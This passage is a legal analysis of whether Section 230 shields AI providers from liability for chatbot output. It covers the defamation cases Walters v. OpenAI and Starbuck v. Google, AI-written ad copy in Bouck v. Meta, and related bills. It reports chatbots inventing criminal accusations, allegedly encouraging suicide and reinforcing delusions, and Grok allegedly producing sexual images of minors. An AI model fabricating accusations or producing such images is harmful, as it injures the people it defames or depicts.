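Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) compared several chatbot designs in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, whereas both sides tend to discuss "the chatbot" as though there were only one. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had a personal interest in the subject because ChatGPT 3.5 falsely reported that he had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Henderson and his coauthors suspect that the model associated Lemley's name with trade secrets because he has written academic articles about them.

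Henderson and colleagues think a basic language model, which imitates the patterns of its training text, is unlikely to have immunity in many cases because it generates new content, though they accept that it sometimes reproduces memorized passages. A system that can only quote existing pages is close to a search engine and has a much better claim to immunity, but even it can lose that protection. They describe one that answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting the part of a medical website headed "Do Not Do This." Although a third party had written every word, the advice was dangerous because the system presented what to avoid as what to do.

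Many chatbots now combine the two designs through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant documents and then writes an answer based on them. The answer resembles a search snippet when it follows its sources. But the system can add a claim that none of the documents contains, and a citation may make that claim more believable.

Companies hire people to write example answers and rate a chatbot's output, partly to make it safer. Henderson and colleagues point out that this makes the company look more like an author, whereas ratings from ordinary users might leave it looking more like a platform. A company could improve its legal position by giving up control over how its chatbot behaves. *Stratton Oakmont* had given websites a similar incentive not to moderate.

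The material contribution test may reduce this problem. If a company trains a model not to accuse people of crimes and the model accuses someone anyway, the training did not contribute to the accusation. The company may still be responsible because its system composed the sentence, but its safety work shouldn't count against it. Feedback that rewarded the model for confident accusations, however, could count against the company.

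Henderson and colleagues also distinguish between a company that builds a model and one that only hosts it. They think a site offering other developers' models probably has immunity for the models' output, even where the developers do not. They oppose both general immunity and broad liability, and want courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage. That is sensible advice, but it is hard for judges to follow because they often decide on immunity before the parties have exchanged evidence about how a system works.

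### One accusation in three versions

The example of the man whom a chatbot falsely accused of embezzling from a charity shows how much the facts matter. In each version below, the result under the material contribution test depends on who supplied the accusation.

Suppose a user types the man's name and asks what he is known for, and the model invents the embezzlement. Volokh's argument is strongest here, because the user supplied only a name and a neutral question, and the accusation did not come from any web page. Even Bambauer and Surdeanu concede that Section 230 probably does not apply when an answer has no basis in the training data. They describe ChatGPT itself as the likely content provider, but (f)(3) requires a "person or entity," and the law does not ordinarily treat software as either. OpenAI therefore probably cannot treat ChatGPT as a second speaker. Miers's current view, that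 chatbots are not autonomous actors, leads to the same result.

The case is harder to decide if the user asks a leading question, such as which crimes the man committed. Bambauer and Surdeanu knew of no case with similar facts and thought a court could rule either way. The AI provider's position still looks weak, because the user assumed only that the man had committed some crime, and the details about embezzlement and the charity came from the model.

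Suppose a former colleague of the man types the whole accusation and asks the chatbot to rewrite it in a more professional tone. Miers's 2023 argument about the prompt is strongest here, because the user supplied what makes the text unlawful and the company's software changed only the style. Perault is still right that the model drafts text, but that matters much less in this case. Volokh's concern about recourse also matters much less, because the man can sue the colleague who circulates the rewritten accusation.

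Much depends on whether the rewrite preserves the meaning. If the colleague wrote that money "went missing while he was treasurer" and the chatbot changed this to "he embezzled the money," it has turned a suspicion into an allegation of crime. Reason quotes Eric Goldman, who suggests that in some cases the law might treat the model and its user as "some kind of co-creators," a status without clear precedent. If courts accept that, (f)(3) seems to deny immunity to both the company and the user.

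Finally, suppose an AI search tool summarizes a newspaper's web page, names the newspaper, and accurately repeats its false report that the man embezzled money. Here the analogy with search results is strong, and the man can still sue the newspaper. Bambauer and Surdeanu argue that a company that restates existing material without adding new meaning is doing a publisher's traditional work. Volokh acknowledges in a footnote that a program that accurately summarizes its training data "may still be immune," even if it uses different words.

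Public Knowledge argues the opposite. In a post, it gives the example of someone who watches conspiracy videos on YouTube and then makes a new video repeating their claims. It argues that this person is liable and cannot blame YouTube. The two sides disagree over what "information" means in the statute. If it means the underlying claim, the newspaper provided it and the AI provider only passed it on, but if it means the particular words, the AI provider created the summary. The material contribution test favors the first reading, because the accusation was defamatory before anyone paraphrased it. But lawyers do not consider the question settled, and Crowell warned clients in August 2026 that even a summary of user reviews may count as new content.

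An inaccurate summary would be much harder to defend. If the newspaper reported that prosecutors had investigated the man and cleared him, but the tool wrote that he had embezzled money, the accusation came from the tool. Citing the newspaper wouldn't help, because it never made the claim.

### Where Reid fits in

Reid has not taken part in this debate, so any comparison must rely on his writing about platforms. His premise that Section 230 covers users' speech is consistent with Volokh's account of it as a law for intermediaries. It is also consistent with Wyden and Cox's view that platforms' right to moderate comes from the First Amendment, though Reid's 2021 post gives Section 230 a larger practical role in protecting moderation decisions. He shares Perault's concern that small companies cannot afford to defend against weak lawsuits.

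Perault wanted to give AI providers a temporary immunity that he thought they lacked, whereas Reid wanted people to be more open to well-justified exceptions to an immunity that platforms already have. The two proposals are compatible because they concern different companies, but Reid's interest in product liability is closer to Public Knowledge's restaurant comparison than to Perault's worries about deployment. Reid would also have reason to resist the James Madison Institute's appeal to the spirit of the statute. In his *Doe v. Snap* post, he objected to judges narrowing the immunity without support in the text. That objection should also apply to a judge who expanded it because AI operates at a large scale, though this is an inference.

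Reid has not addressed the issues that most divide the other writers. He has not said whether a prompt makes the user the creator of the answer, or whether training a model with human feedback makes the company an author. He distinguishes a platform's speech from its users' speech, but that distinction does not settle when rewording someone else's accusation makes it the company's own speech.

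## What courts and Congress have done with the question

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Section 230 protects an AI provider from liability for what its chatbot writes. Fortune (2025) reported in October that no court had ruled on AI-generated content, and in August 2026 Crowell called it "an issue of first impression," meaning one without precedent. But judges have ruled, with different results, on AI tools that rewrite advertisements and on AI that ranks or moderates other people's posts.

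### Why the chatbot cases went around Section 230

*Walters v. OpenAI* closely resembles the example of the man falsely accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT made up a link between the radio host Mark Walters and an embezzlement scheme, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, the trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. According to *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact, and that OpenAI's work to reduce such errors showed it had not been negligent.

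OpenAI could have invoked Section 230 but didn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests this was because the company had no need to risk a bad ruling on the statute when it could win under ordinary defamation law. This is a guess about strategy, but a sensible one, since a loss on Section 230 would have helped later plaintiffs.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff's choice of claims mattered more. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. According to Henson's *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, the complaint alleged that Setzer had developed a romantic, addictive relationship with a chatbot called Daenerys. Garcia's lawyers argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product and that the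 defendants had been negligent.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. According to Quinn Emanuel, she found it plausible that the defendants owed a duty of care, because chatbots that imitate people pose foreseeable risks. She declined to resolve at that stage any defense that depended on treating the defendants as publishers. The company had relied on the First Amendment, but the judge was not prepared to hold so early that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants do not seem to have invoked Section 230. AI Standard of Care, an anonymous website, says they did not, and Quinn Emanuel's account is consistent with that. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the claims or an appeals court reviewed the ruling.

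A plaintiff does not automatically avoid Section 230 by calling a chatbot a product, because a complaint that a chatbot encouraged a suicide is still partly about what the chatbot wrote. But courts had allowed some claims about platforms' own designs before *Garcia*, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Other families could then use *Garcia* as a model.

The most recent ruling on a chatbot's own answers is the Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over 22 outputs from Google's AI. The outputs falsely linked him to sexual assaults and described him as having shot a man in the leg, among other things. He had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot but dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

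On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's suit against Google. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to allege damages, publication to anyone else, or actual malice (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is). Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams did not mention Section 230 in the opinion.

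The ruling is a limited victory for Starbuck. Under Delaware law, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, so Adams would not disregard the chatbot's "admission" that Google had deliberately engineered it to be biased against him. She also credited, for now, its statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. A chatbot that invents criminal convictions is not a reliable source on its own design, and Starbuck will need better evidence after discovery, when the two sides exchange documents and testimony. Google left Section 230 out of its motion to dismiss but may still raise it, because omitting a defense from that motion does not ordinarily forfeit it. Starbuck's lawyer has already responded to that defense in the Daily Journal article, which argues that the statute cannot protect statements a chatbot made up.

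Courts will have many more opportunities to rule. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve product liability suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July, there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

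OpenAI has continued to use other defenses. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a First Amendment defense, which the widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

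### Tools that rewrite an advertisement

Meta raised Section 230 as a defense in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* and lost on that issue. The plaintiffs were victims of a pump-and-dump scheme, in which criminals talk up a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026), they had clicked on Facebook and Instagram ads in which well-known figures such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank* seemed to promote an investment. They alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images to go with an advertiser's message.

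On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the case. He applied the material contribution test. The ads were unlawful because of their false statements, and the complaint alleged that Meta's software had written some of those statements. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the wording, but "that language is still the creation of Meta." The blog post *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) reported that he let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment, and aiding and abetting fraud proceed.

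Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) offers one reading of the decision, under which Section 230 does not cover what a model newly creates, as opposed to text it repeats verbatim from a user or another source. If other courts adopt that reading, an AI provider whose chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime is in a worse position than Meta, because the scammers wanted a fraudulent ad, while a user who asks what a man is known for has not asked for a defamatory answer.

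Seeborg relied on *Forrest v. Meta Platforms*, a 2024 decision by another judge of the same court. The plaintiff alleged that Meta's tools "mix and match" advertisers' images, text and video and use generative AI to find the version people are most likely to respond to, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*. That seems a weaker reason to deny immunity than the one in *Bouck*, where the software had allegedly written new false statements. Rearranging a scammer's material may make a fraud more effective, but the false statements still come from the scammer.

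Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* investors' case on June 11, under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a 1998 law that bars many state-law class actions over false statements in securities sales. To get around Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta helped make the false statements, and that argument brought their case within the 1998 law. In July, another judge held that the same law barred two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*. These cases illustrate Reid's 2021 point that removing the immunity does not by itself create liability.

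Plaintiffs may also struggle to show what a company knew. Meta told Seeborg that software, not a person, had reviewed the ads, and he replied that giving the job to a program did not allow Meta to claim ignorance. Goldman's blog criticized him for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine can be said to "know" something. A version of this problem will arise in defamation cases against AI providers. In *Starbuck*, Adams wrote that the plaintiff must eventually prove that the people at Google responsible for the output acted with actual malice.

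Lawsuits over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, may test the boundary between helping a user and creating something new. Three Tennessee teenagers allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) thought their suit could test Section 230. Women have brought a separate proposed class action, which a California judge declined to pause or move to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, in November 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*. The states allege that Grok's "spicy mode" produced sexual images of real people without their consent.

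Grok's developer can blame its users more plausibly than OpenAI could in *Walters*, because someone who requests a sexual image of a real person intends much of the harm. But the original photograph was harmless until Grok altered it, so under *Bouck* the developer would probably have contributed materially. If the states can show that "spicy mode" invited such requests, they could also cite *Accusearch*, where the defendant had solicited orders for illegal material.

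### AI that only ranks or moderates

Companies have done better when their software doesn't change the content. On the same day as *Bouck*, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a suit by people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements for a similar scheme. The plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claims because the scammers alone had decided to use the plaintiffs' likenesses and lie about their endorsements, while Meta had supplied neutral tools for distributing the ads. The cases came out differently because the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged different things about Meta's tools, which gives future plaintiffs a reason to look for AI-written text.

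AI moderation has also kept its Section 230 protection so far. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), a user sued over a suspended account. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a judge of the same California court held that Section 230 protected X even though it had allegedly used AI to choose the account. Courts have long read (c)(1) to protect traditional publishing decisions, including removing users' posts, even though the choice to suspend someone may be X's own.

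Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms. In July 2025, a New York appeals court held in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms* that it does, and warned that platforms would otherwise face nearly unlimited liability for other people's content. The Third Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson*. Quinn Emanuel describes a narrower approach by a California appeals court in *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), which let a discrimination claim proceed because Facebook's own algorithm had allegedly discriminated in selecting who would see an ad. A platform can therefore be liable even when an advertiser's ad is lawful, if the platform's software distributes it unlawfully.

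### What an early refusal decides

The *Bouck* ruling against immunity was preliminary. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true, so Seeborg decided only that Meta would lack immunity if its tools had done what the investors described. Meta could have contested those allegations later with evidence. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision binds no other court and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it. The dismissal in June makes an endorsement less likely, because an appeal would mainly concern securities law.

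In *California v. Meta* (August 2026), the Ninth Circuit treated Section 230 as a defense against liability and held that a company cannot immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply it. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that companies will have to fight long and expensive cases first. Many of those cases will settle before an appeals court hears them. A plaintiff who loses an entire case under Section 230, by contrast, can appeal at once. The Ninth Circuit's first decision on a chatbot's answers may therefore come from a case in which the trial judge accepted the defense.

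### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Congress could settle the question faster than the courts. On June 14, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 1993, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Hawley's office, the bill would have removed Section 230 immunity in civil claims and criminal prosecutions "involving the use or provision of generative AI." The sponsors cited fake images of real people and said they wanted to avoid repeating Congress's mistakes with social media.

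The main objection was that the bill was too broad, because it defined generative AI by what a system could produce, not by what it did in a particular case. A language model used only to filter spam or rank comments would meet the definition because it can also write. If a website used such a model to accurately translate a user's libelous comment, a lawsuit over the comment would arguably "involve" generative AI, and the website could lose its immunity for the user's libel. A court might have required a closer connection between the AI and the harm, but the website would have had to pay to argue for one. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* also objected that a company using AI would lose protection for other people's speech.

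The bill would have had the least effect on the problem that most worried its sponsors. An AI provider whose chatbot invents an accusation probably lacks immunity already, but the bill would have made ranking and moderation, which courts have mostly protected, riskier. In 2021 Reid had favored exceptions for specific laws, whereas the bill singled out a technology and left plaintiffs to find a law that the company had broken, which suggests he would have had doubts about it.

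In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He argued that parents should be able to sue AI companies as they could any other company. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Cruz agreed that Section 230 was too broad, but he complained that the Commerce Committee had not considered the bill and said he preferred targeted liability to "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on an industry competing with China's. The bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

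In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Hawley's earlier bill, S. 1993, did not provide such a claim.

The White House has moved in the other direction, asking Congress in its 2026 framework for AI legislation to stop states from penalizing AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. That could help xAI if a user deliberately requests an illegal image, but it would do little for a company whose chatbot makes up a crime in answer to an innocent question, because no third party has done anything unlawful. Many cases will be less clear, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes a "grey area" between a developer's obligations in designing a system and its liability for what others do with it.
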